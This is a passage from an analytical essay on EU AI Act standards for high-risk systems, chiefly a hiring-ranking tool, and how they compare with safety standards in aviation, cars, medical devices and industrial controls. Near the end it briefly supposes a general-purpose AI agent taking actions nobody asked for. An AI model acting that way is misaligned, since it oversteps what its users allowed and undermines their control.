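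The last two routes involve more paperwork. The provider has to list the requirements that no cited standard or common specification fully covers, and justify its own measures with objective evidence. Until the other European standards are finished, that list will include all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

Clause 5 deals with management. Top management adopts a quality policy, provides the resources and assigns responsibilities. One specific role must be responsible for overseeing risk management and approving risk control measures. The provider may outsource tasks but remains responsible for them. This helps accountability because an authority investigating the ranking tool will know whom to ask.

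Clause 6 covers the risk that the management system does not work and leaves the risk that the AI system harms someone to clause 8. It also requires the provider to set quality objectives that the provider can verify. The provider could choose a ratio of 0.80 as an objective for the ranking tool, but the clause requires only that objectives take account of the applicable requirements. Clause 7 covers resources, including staff, infrastructure, security of supply and time, and requires the provider to make sure that its staff are competent.

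Clause 8 covers product development from inception through design to testing, including data management and product documentation. It relies on a distinction between verification, which confirms with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation, which also considers whether those requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose. If the provider has specified a minimum ratio of 0.65, a hiring tool with a ratio of 0.70 passes verification. Whether 0.65 is adequate for hiring is a matter for validation. An auditor can ask the provider to justify that figure, but the standard is written for every sector and gives no number to compare the answer with.

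Clause 9 covers the time after release: suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring, nonconformities and serious incidents. A serious incident can be a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, even if nobody is injured, so unlawful discrimination by the ranking tool could qualify. The Act generally requires the provider to report such an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Clause 10 requires the provider to review and improve the management system. An annex describes how to consult the people an AI system affects, but the annex is informative, so a provider can skip it.

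The legal effect of EN 18286's citation is less clear for providers than it should be. According to the European Commission's standardisation request, the presumption of conformity concerns the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17. But the Commission writes as though standards can give a presumption for Article 17 too. The 2026 amendments mention a presumption for both groups of articles, but only for future standards that combine the Act with product laws. A regulator will probably not act against a company for following a standard that the Commission has endorsed. No court has settled the point, since the duties do not apply yet.

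The citation of EN 18286 helps only with the provider's duties as an organisation. A provider that follows the standard fully must still show that its ranking tool meets Articles 9 to 15.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

CEN and CENELEC did not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, although doing so could have saved years and European standardisation prefers international standards where they fit. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office saw the international standard as only a partial match for the Act. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that the standard was unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

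ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose the ranking tool's bias exposes its provider to lawsuits with an expected cost of €200,000, and a repair would cost €500,000. A company that considers only risks to itself might well leave the tool alone. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to consider individuals and society too, but lets it decide how much weight to give them. Under the Act, the cost of the lawsuits does not count as a risk. The harm is to the applicants, and Article 9 requires the provider to reduce it as far as technically feasible.

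An equally important difference is that a company largely chooses the purpose of its ISO/IEC 42001 management system, whereas the purpose under EN 18286 is compliance with the Act.

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 still has a head start on EN 18286, because the draft adapts several of the ISO standard's clauses on management and objectives and includes an annex showing how the two documents correspond. But the company will have to redo much of its risk assessment, and the Commission was right to see a mismatch here. The Commission replaced one process standard with another, though, so any threshold would have to be found in the standards for Articles 9 to 15.

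### The draft on risk management

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), supports Article 9 and covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to its scope, it requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If any general standard limited how much risk an AI system may pose, it would probably be this one. The public comment period on the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ended on 11 November 2026.

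The draft's clauses lay out a process in roughly this order:

1. Management adopts a policy for setting criteria, and the provider writes criteria both for individual risks and for the overall risk that remains after all precautions.
2. The provider describes the system's purpose and foreseeable misuse, identifies how the system could cause harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm.
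3. It compares each risk with the criteria.
4. It tests the system according to a written plan, in real-world conditions where appropriate.
5. It applies control measures in a set order of preference, checks that they work and evaluates what risk remains.
6. It evaluates the overall remaining risk and reviews the whole process.
7. After release it collects information about the system in use and acts on it.

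The records go into a risk management file. An outsider with access to the file could follow every decision, which most rejected applicants cannot do today. But the provider writes the criteria in the first step, and the results of all the later steps depend on those criteria.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, license the same ranking model and sell it under their own names, which makes each a provider under the Act. Both test it on 2,000 men and 2,000 women and get rates of 30% for men and 21% for women, a ratio of 0.70. The table shows how each company might use the process.

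| Step | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The lowest group's selection rate shall be at least 0.80 of the highest group's | No group's selection rate shall be more than 10 percentage points below the highest group's |
| Justification | A long-used American rule of thumb | Recruiters who worked without the tool had a gap of 11 points |
| Result | 0.70, unacceptable | 9 points, acceptable |
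| Control measure | Retrains the tool until it shortlists 480 women | Advises employers to look at applicants just below the cut-off |
| Declared outcome | Acceptable at 0.80 | Acceptable at 0.70 |

Both criteria are objective in that anyone can check whether the tool meets them, and both companies have a reason, a test and a complete file. Yet 60 more women in every 2,000 reach the shortlist with Alder's version than with Birch's. Birch's criterion is also much weaker than it looks, because for a job where the tool shortlists only 10% of the men, it would allow the tool to shortlist no women.

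Several things could stop Birch. Because Article 9 requires it to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, an authority could point to Alder's version as proof that a ratio of 0.80 is feasible. Under the draft, providers are also expected to consider the state of the art, defined as generally accepted good practice. This would count against Birch if most providers resemble Alder, but if most resemble Birch, 0.70 is the accepted practice. Two annexes, on criteria for fundamental rights and on the evidence behind criteria, might show that Birch's percentage-point rule is a poor choice, but both are only informative. Equality law also applies whatever the standard contains, although EU equality law has no fixed ratio either.

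If the Official Journal cites prEN 18228 in its present form, Birch can claim the presumption of conformity because it followed a careful procedure. The authority would then have to show that Birch's criterion was wrong, without a figure in the standard to rely on. This is a serious weakness in the draft, at least for hiring.

The committee has a good reason for leaving out risk levels, since no single level would suit exam scoring, border control and hiring. Bisconti and Galisai's sectoral thresholds would solve this problem if someone wrote the sectoral standards. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request further standards that combine the Act with existing product laws. Those standards could eventually set thresholds for AI in products such as medical devices. They will not set a threshold for the ranking tool, because no such product law covers recruitment software.

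### The remaining drafts

Five more drafts cover most of Articles 10 to 15. CEN-CENELEC called EN 18286 the first standard published for the Act, so all five were unfinished when it came out in mid-2026.

| Draft | What the Act requires | Latest status | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1, logging, transparency and human oversight | Automatic logs, clear instructions and effective oversight | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 | None known |
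| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | "Appropriate" levels, with accuracy stated in the instructions | Unpublished in mid-2026 | None known |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Resistance to attacks, such as tampering with training data | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 | None known |
| prEN 18283, bias | Examination of data for bias, and measures against it | Unpublished in mid-2026 | None known |
| prEN 18284, datasets | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Unpublished in mid-2026 | None known |

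"None known" means that a draft may still contain a figure. It could appear in any clause or annex, and the complete drafts are not free to read (DIN charges from €173.40 for the one on risk management).

The Act itself sets a few numerical requirements. Providers must keep logs for at least six months, and at least two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no minimum level of accuracy, but providers must state the level their systems reach. The standard on accuracy could ensure that providers use the same measure, so that buyers can at least compare their tools.

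The draft on bias could also be very useful without setting a threshold. It could specify which applicants to count, so that a provider couldn't improve its ratio by leaving out those an automatic filter had rejected. It could also require both a ratio and a gap in percentage points, which would expose Birch's criterion.

Under the 2026 amendments, a high-risk AI system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. Some providers may therefore not need prEN 18282.

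### The Commission's checklist for standards

Before it cites a standard, the Commission reviews it against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Officials already used this checklist for the review of February 2025. They have chosen to do the final assessments for the AI Act themselves instead of relying on outside consultants. The criteria that the Commission described to the Ombudsman are these:

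- The requirements fit EU legislation.
- The standard does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably.
- The wording is clear and leaves no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not a company's competence or resources.

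EN 18286 conflicts with the last criterion because one of its clauses covers resources and competence and another sets out duties for top management. The Commission cited it anyway, and it's hard to see how it could have done otherwise. Article 17 requires providers to manage their resources and to assign responsibilities to management and staff, so a standard that dealt only with products could not have covered those requirements. The criterion suits a standard for a toy or a lift, where what matters is whether the finished object is safe. Here it conflicts with the requirement that a standard fit the legislation, and the legislation has to take precedence.

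Articles 10 to 15 mostly concern the AI system and its data, so the standards for them can and should contain requirements that someone can test on the system. If JTC 21 instead filled these standards with duties to plan, document and review, the Commission could not use Article 17 to justify them.

The draft on risk management lies in between. Article 9 requires a process, so the draft has to place some requirements on the provider, and it includes clauses on management and staff competence. Its bigger problem is the ban on arbitrary choices. Alder and Birch reached opposite conclusions about the same test result, and each could claim to have followed the draft. A defender could reply that a choice with written reasons is not arbitrary, but the ban would exclude very little if the Commission accepted every such choice.

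Requiring tests to be reproducible leaves the same gap. Two testers can both find a ratio of 0.70 and objectively verify that the tool meets Birch's criterion and fails Alder's, so whether the tool passes still depends on who wrote the criterion.

### Which systems providers may assess themselves

For most high-risk systems in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control in Article 43. No outside body tests the system or reads its technical documentation before the provider declares conformity. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, uses the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that design and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the sign that a product complies with EU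 law.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the only systems in Annex III that can involve a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the requirements may choose internal control, which means assessing its own system. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. As long as the Official Journal cites no standard for Articles 9 to 15 and the Commission adopts no common specifications, a provider of biometric systems cannot choose internal control. A finished set of standards would remove a compulsory outside check, so it matters a good deal whether their requirements are hard to meet.

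AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Under the amended Article 43, adding AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. Notified bodies already designated under those product laws may also assess the AI if they have shown the necessary competence and independence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

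The ranking tool falls under internal control whether or not its provider uses any standard, so Birch can write the criterion, run the test, judge the result and sign the declaration. National market surveillance authorities can investigate later, and breaches of a provider's duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (smaller companies face the lower of the two). These penalties are much stronger than under ISO/IEC 42001, where the worst consequence is losing a certificate. But few applicants will know that Birch's criterion exists, and the first outsider to examine it may be an official responding to a rejected applicant's complaint.

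## How aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial controls are held to standards

Birch could not sell a flight computer the way it sells its ranking tool. Aviation authorities decide how rare a dangerous failure must be, and they examine the manufacturer's evidence before the aircraft carries passengers. Industrial controls, cars and medical devices are held to standards in some of the same ways. Six points are useful for comparing all four fields with AI: how a field grades hazards, whether it sets numerical targets, which tests it requires, who approves a product, who must report incidents, and what happens to a company that fails to meet the requirements.

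Aviation, the obvious model for anyone who wants firm thresholds for AI, sets them for an aircraft's systems but holds the software in those systems to a process standard. The other three fields largely treat software the same way.

### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

US rules for large aeroplanes require any catastrophic system failure to be "extremely improbable" and don't allow a single fault to cause one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each aircraft type, defines "extremely improbable" numerically in its guidance. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, classes the failures by their effects, and shows that each is rare enough for its class.

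The class also determines how much work the manufacturer must do on the software. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, has five levels, each with its own number of objectives. Someone other than the author of the work must check some of these objectives. The counts in the table are from *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015).

| Effect of a failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Of these, checked independently |
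|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D | 26 | 5 |
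| None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The figure of one in a billion comes from rough arithmetic in the 1960s. According to the FAA, the British authorities who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. It was impractical to add up every hazard on an aircraft to prove that it met this target, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the target: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

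Neither the tenth nor the 100 was a precise measurement. The FAA has kept the resulting number because aircraft designed to meet it and the rule against single faults have been acceptably safe in service. A committee writing an AI standard could start from a rough threshold too, as long as someone collected the accident data to check it.

The FAA doesn't accept a calculated failure probability on its own, and even 10⁻⁹ will not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. For some equipment, such as emergency exits and lighting, the agency doesn't use probabilities at all. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios for calculating how often this equipment would fail, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

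### Why DO-178C sets no failure rate

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed DO-178C, their standard for airborne software, in 2011. It is voluntary, since a manufacturer may propose another method, but nearly everyone uses it. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant that uses the standard should satisfy every objective for its software level.

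Most objectives are about evidence. At Level D, the developer shows that the software's main requirements match those of the larger system and that the finished program meets them. The developer also tracks versions and problem reports. Level C adds detailed requirements between the main ones and the code, as well as tests that run every statement in the program. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but twelve more independent checks.

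None of the 71 objectives is a failure rate. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that none of them directly measures whether the software is correct, let alone what it contributes to safety.

The target failure rate is too low to verify by testing. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but the FAA accepts that this is impossible or impractical for a complex one. Software faults, unlike worn parts, are present from the start and cause failures when particular inputs trigger them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that testing one unit against such a low target would take over a million years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases, and that in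 those cases a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But he doubts that standards will require quantification, since it is not practical in every case.

How can evidence about a process support a claim about failures at all? Rushby offers a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no faults, and *q* the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight. The probability of *n* flights without a software failure is then

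*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. If all the reviews and tests justify 99% confidence that the software is faultless, the whole fleet has at least a 99% chance of never having a software failure, even over 100 million flights. Authorities can also use evidence from service, because a new type starts with few aircraft and each period without a failure supports a prediction for the next.

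This reasoning does not apply to most AI. Nobody thinks that a ranking tool or a large language model is faultless, so *p* is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on *q*, which somebody has to measure. Measurement is much easier in hiring because the tolerable error is much larger. A tester with 4,000 old applications can distinguish a ratio of 0.70 from one of 0.80. Providers of hiring tools therefore cannot justify relying on a process standard as aviation did for software, on the grounds that the target could not be tested.

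### What the aviation record shows

Around 2013, Holloway wrote in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aviation accident to a software error. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a single sensor gave false readings, and a flight-control function responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, and DO-178C isn't designed to catch that. It relies on a separate safety process to get the system's requirements right, and *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) lists this dependence first among its observations about the standard. Boeing's safety assessment had rated this kind of malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. This is a concern for AI because deciding what a hiring tool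 should do is harder than checking that it does it.

Aviation supplements its process standard with government action after accidents. In this case, authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide, for 20 months in the United States, and Congress changed the law. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly.

It's less certain how much of aviation's generally good record is due to DO-178C. Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that this standard, or its equivalents for cars and industrial controls, works. The software might be safe because its developers are careful rather than because they followed the standard, and several participants in a workshop Graydon and Holloway organised thought that the best teams would do as well without standards. They suggested that one way a standard could help is by giving certifiers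 leverage. An official who can refuse approval can demand a safer design even if the standard's text is vague, but no official has this power over most AI systems.

### Industrial controls and cars

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each has a target range for dangerous failures, which depends on how often the safety system has to act:

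| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems that rarely act | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems that act often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a reactor gets too high once every ten years, and the company is allowed at most one explosion every 20,000 years. The safety system can then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 3.

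The general standard provides the method and the scale, but the company or a public authority decides whether one explosion in 20,000 years is tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, has treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public as roughly the most that anyone should have to tolerate.

The failure rates in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard lists techniques and recommends more of them, or recommends them more strongly, as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

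ISO 26262 adapts this approach to the electronics in cars. The manufacturer judges how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often a car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. A malfunction that could kill people, in a situation that arises on almost every drive and that few drivers could control, gets the highest level, D. If any one of the three judgements is a step milder, the level drops to C. At level D, random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard again lists methods. Graydon and Holloway note that, unlike DO-178C, ISO 26262 includes its own hazard assessment, though this covers only the failure of electrical and electronic components. The standard lets the manufacturer decide whether to fit a safety feature such as stability control at all, a decision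 that may matter more than how reliably the components work.

ISO 26262 is voluntary, but cars must also meet binding rules. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves each type before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, much as providers assess their own hiring tools under the AI Act's internal control. But the US government sets the criteria for cars, whereas Birch chooses what counts as a pass for the tool it assesses. A US rule on frontal crashes, for example, limits chest compression to 63 mm in a dummy the size of an average man. The government can buy a car, crash it, measure the dummy and order a recall. Self-assessment is much less worrying when the threshold is public and anyone with a test track can repeat the test.

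### Medical devices

The main risk management standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. The scope section of the European draft on AI risk management contains almost the same sentence. On paper, a company that makes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, therefore has much the same freedom as Alder and Birch to decide how much risk is acceptable.

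IEC 62304 sorts medical device software into three classes: A if a failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of injury, B if it could cause an injury that is not serious, and C if it could cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers don't have to estimate a software failure rate, because the standard requires them to assume that the software will fail and consider what would happen next. If a mechanical valve outside a drug pump's software would prevent an overdose, the software may belong in a lower class, which requires less design documentation. This approach would suit many AI systems. An employer could assume that its tool for ranking job applicants will sometimes reject good ones, and ask what would catch the mistake.

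What medical devices have that hiring tools lack is a regulator that reads the file. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses standards in four steps:

1. It reviews a published standard and recognises all or part of it in a public database.
2. A manufacturer applying to sell a device declares that it conforms to the recognised standard.
3. The FDA can accept this declaration in place of some of the test data, though it may ask to see the data.
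4. It decides whether to let the device onto the market, usually by comparing it with a similar one already on sale.

Falsifying the declaration is illegal. The European presumption of conformity also lets a company rely on a standard, but no official has to make a decision like the fourth one for a hiring tool. The FDA exempts most low-risk devices from review.

Some device standards contain hard limits. IEC 60601-1, the standard for electrical safety, limits the current that can leak through a patient in normal operation from a part suitable for contact with the heart to 10 millionths of an ampere. Thresholds for AI are more likely to come from the approval of a particular product. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. In a trial with 900 patients, the program had to find more than 85% of the people with the disease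 and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The company had committed to these thresholds before the trial, so it could not change them afterwards.

After a medical device goes on sale, US manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that it may have caused, and the FDA publishes the reports. This reporting matters because outside approval can fail, as it did when a French company filled certified breast implants with industrial silicone.

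### The six points compared

The AI column describes the general standards and the EU AI Act, which has the most detailed requirements. AI inside an aircraft, car or medical device also comes under the rules for that product.

| | Aircraft | Industrial controls | Cars | Medical devices | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading of hazards | Five classes, by effect | Four levels, by how much risk the safety system must remove | Four levels, by severity, exposure and control | Three software classes, by possible injury | The Act lists high-risk uses but doesn't grade them further |
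| Numerical targets | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures; none for software alone | Failure rates for hardware; none for software alone | Failure rates for hardware; crash limits | Electrical limits; accuracy targets for some products | None for behaviour in the general standards |
| Prescribed tests | Ground, flight or simulator tests where needed; software coverage tests | Techniques that depend on the level | Crash tests and tests of some automated functions | Electrical tests; clinical trials for some devices | Test methods exist, but providers mostly choose their own |
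| Independent approval | An authority certifies each type | Varies; buyers often ask for an outside certificate | An authority in Europe and Japan; the manufacturer in the US | A regulator or notified body, except for most low-risk devices | The provider, for most high-risk uses |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory | Employers report serious accidents | Manufacturers report safety defects | Mandatory, with a public US database | Mandatory under the Act for serious incidents with high-risk systems |
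| Legal consequence | Refusal of a certificate, grounding | Prosecution, liability | Recall, loss of approval | Refusal of approval, recall | Fines and withdrawal in the EU; patchy elsewhere |

The four fields are most like AI in their software standards, which all govern how people work. Their additional safeguards are mostly outside those standards: limits that the company did not write, review of the evidence before sale in the riskier cases, ongoing accident reports, and an authority that can stop the product. A law that copied only the process standards would copy the part whose benefits Graydon and Holloway found hardest to demonstrate.

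Industrial controls show that a field doesn't need every element. No single body approves all products, but a plant owner has strong reasons to ask for a certificate, because an explosion would destroy the plant and could lead to prosecution. By contrast, an employer with a biased ranking tool might never notice the damage.

### How these fields are adding AI to their standards

All four fields must now deal with machine learning, and aviation has been the most cautious. For software above Level D, DO-178C calls for developers to trace requirements through the design to the code that implements them. A neural network's behaviour comes from many numbers learned from data, and an inspector can't match an individual number to a requirement. In 2019, the engineering association SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial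 Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of how and why the existing standards are unreliable for AI.

The committee is writing a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) are due in mid-2027.

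Developers don't have to wait for this standard if the stakes are low. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) shows that a machine-learning system can satisfy the Level D objectives, despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and ordinary software development. Level D has no objectives for detailed requirements, which are the hardest part for a neural network. It makes sense to gain experience with functions whose failure would be only a nuisance before using machine learning to control the aircraft.

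European regulators are similarly moving from general to specific requirements. In response to the EU AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan (September 2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as moving towards such domain-specific requirements. Bisconti and Galisai recommend this division between general and domain-specific standards for AI as a whole, and in aviation EASA is responsible for writing the domain-specific ones.

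For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 to AI and covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The standard lists the topics the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a pass mark for how well the vehicle drives.

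UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, does set one. Suppose a slower car cuts in front of the automated one. In the regulation's original version, if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision, in seconds, is more than

*v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a hard but achievable braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. An automated car travelling 10 metres per second faster than the other vehicle must avoid the crash if more than about 1.18 seconds remain. The threshold applies to what the automated system does, whether or not the manufacturer used machine learning to build it. Regulators could set this threshold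 because the regulation covers one task on one kind of road. The UN forum responsible for it also set a target of June 2026 for a broader regulation on automated driving, which was to rely much more on safety cases and audits of the manufacturer.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes what the manufacturer may change, how it will test each new version and what results the version must achieve. Updates that stay within the plan need no new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a provider determines in advance. This could be useful for a ranking tool that is retrained every few months, although the tool's provider would approve its own plan.

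Industrial controls have the least developed standards for AI so far. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, connects AI with IEC 61508 but sets no requirements. It classifies a use of AI by whether the AI takes part in a safety function, helps engineers develop one, could interfere with one, or has nothing to do with safety. It separately classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards are adequate for it, could be adequate with additional measures, or are inadequate. ISO and IEC have been developing a fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow the report.

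### The objection that general-purpose AI has no fixed use

A flight computer has a known job, so engineers can list what happens if it fails. A single language model might write a poem, summarise a medical record and operate a company's email account within an hour. Nobody can list all its failures or build a test that represents everything people will do with it. On this view, comparing AI with aircraft is unfair. The UN rules on driving seem to support that, since they are most precise about one motorway manoeuvre and become less precise as the range of situations grows.

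A standard can grade how a model is used, even if it cannot grade the model itself. Standards in older fields already work this way. The same kind of processor can run a toy or a flight computer, and DO-178C assigns software a level based on what its failure could do to the aircraft. ISO 26262 has a procedure for components whose final use the developer does not know. The developer documents its assumptions about the use and provides evidence for them, and the carmaker that installs the component must check that the assumptions hold. A company that sells a language model could likewise give its assumptions and evidence to the provider that builds a ranking tool on it.

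The reply is convincing for the ranking tool, which scores applicants. The selection rates don't depend on whether a language model or a simple formula produces the scores. The same applies to most of the high-risk uses in the AI Act's Annex III, such as exam scoring and credit scoring. The lack of thresholds for these systems has little to do with the nature of general-purpose AI.

The reply has two gaps. First, the tool's provider depends on a supplier that may change the model at any time. When an aircraft manufacturer modifies a certified design, the FAA expects it to at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. A hiring-tool provider needs to know about each new version of the model and have a contract that gives it time to repeat its tests.

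Second, grading by use misses harms outside any declared use. Someone might ask a general-purpose model for help with a cyberattack, or an agent might take an action nobody asked for. The company building the hiring tool can't be expected to foresee these cases, and a grade for hiring would not cover them. The objection holds here, and the company that trains the model would have to deal with the hazard before anyone decides how to use it.

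## The view that standards should govern how organisations work

Most general AI standards specify how companies should work, not what results they must achieve. There is a serious theory behind this approach, though a sceptic could say that committees chose it to avoid an argument. Two scholars at Harvard developed the theory for meat plants and chemical factories, long before anyone wrote a management standard for AI.

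Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a company's activity into planning, acting and output, and a government can intervene at any of these stages. It can order a factory to install a particular filter, or it can limit the factory's emissions. It can also use management-based regulation, which requires the company to study its own hazards, choose measures against them and keep records. ISO/IEC 42001 contains much the same requirements, though companies adopt it voluntarily.

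Which approach suits a problem depends on how cheaply the government can measure the output and how much the companies differ. If the output is cheap to measure, a limit on it works well, because each company can find the cheapest way to comply. If the companies are alike and their technology is stable, the government can prescribe a technology. Management-based regulation suits problems where the output is costly to measure and the companies are too varied, or change too fast, for one technology to work for all of them.

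Contaminated meat is one of these problems. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but a plant sometimes has to ship perishable meat before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told meat and poultry plants to analyse their own hazards. Each plant lists what could go wrong at every stage, picks the points where it can control the danger, such as an oven, and sets a limit for each point. It monitors those points, records the readings and corrects any failures. Inspectors can read all the records.

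Afterwards the department found Salmonella 10% to 60% less often, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such before-and-after figures don't rule out other causes. One likely cause is the maximum Salmonella rates that the same 1996 rule set for raw meat and poultry, so the figures don't test the effect of planning alone. The department also reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations at 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

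### The argument applied to AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, extend the theory to AI, which they call "too heterogeneous and dynamic" for fixed paths. Unlike a fixed guardrail, a leash allows some movement but needs a person to hold it. They base their case on the variety of AI's uses, how fast it changes, the developer's knowledge and the value of records.

AI causes very different kinds of harm. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that favoured men, and a London coroner found that social media had contributed to a girl's suicide. No single test could have caught all three problems. But Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for narrow tasks, and expect AI-assisted car brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes. Ranking job applicants is also a narrow task, and selection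 rates are easy to measure, so hiring tools are good candidates for a performance standard by Coglianese and Lazer's criteria. The variety of possible harms is a much stronger argument against relying on performance tests for general-purpose models.

The speed of change is mainly a reason to avoid rules about design. A standard that prescribed a type of neural network would soon be useless, but a duty to reassess the system after each significant change would still make sense. Thresholds, such as a minimum ratio for hiring tools, can also last if they apply to a use instead of a technique.

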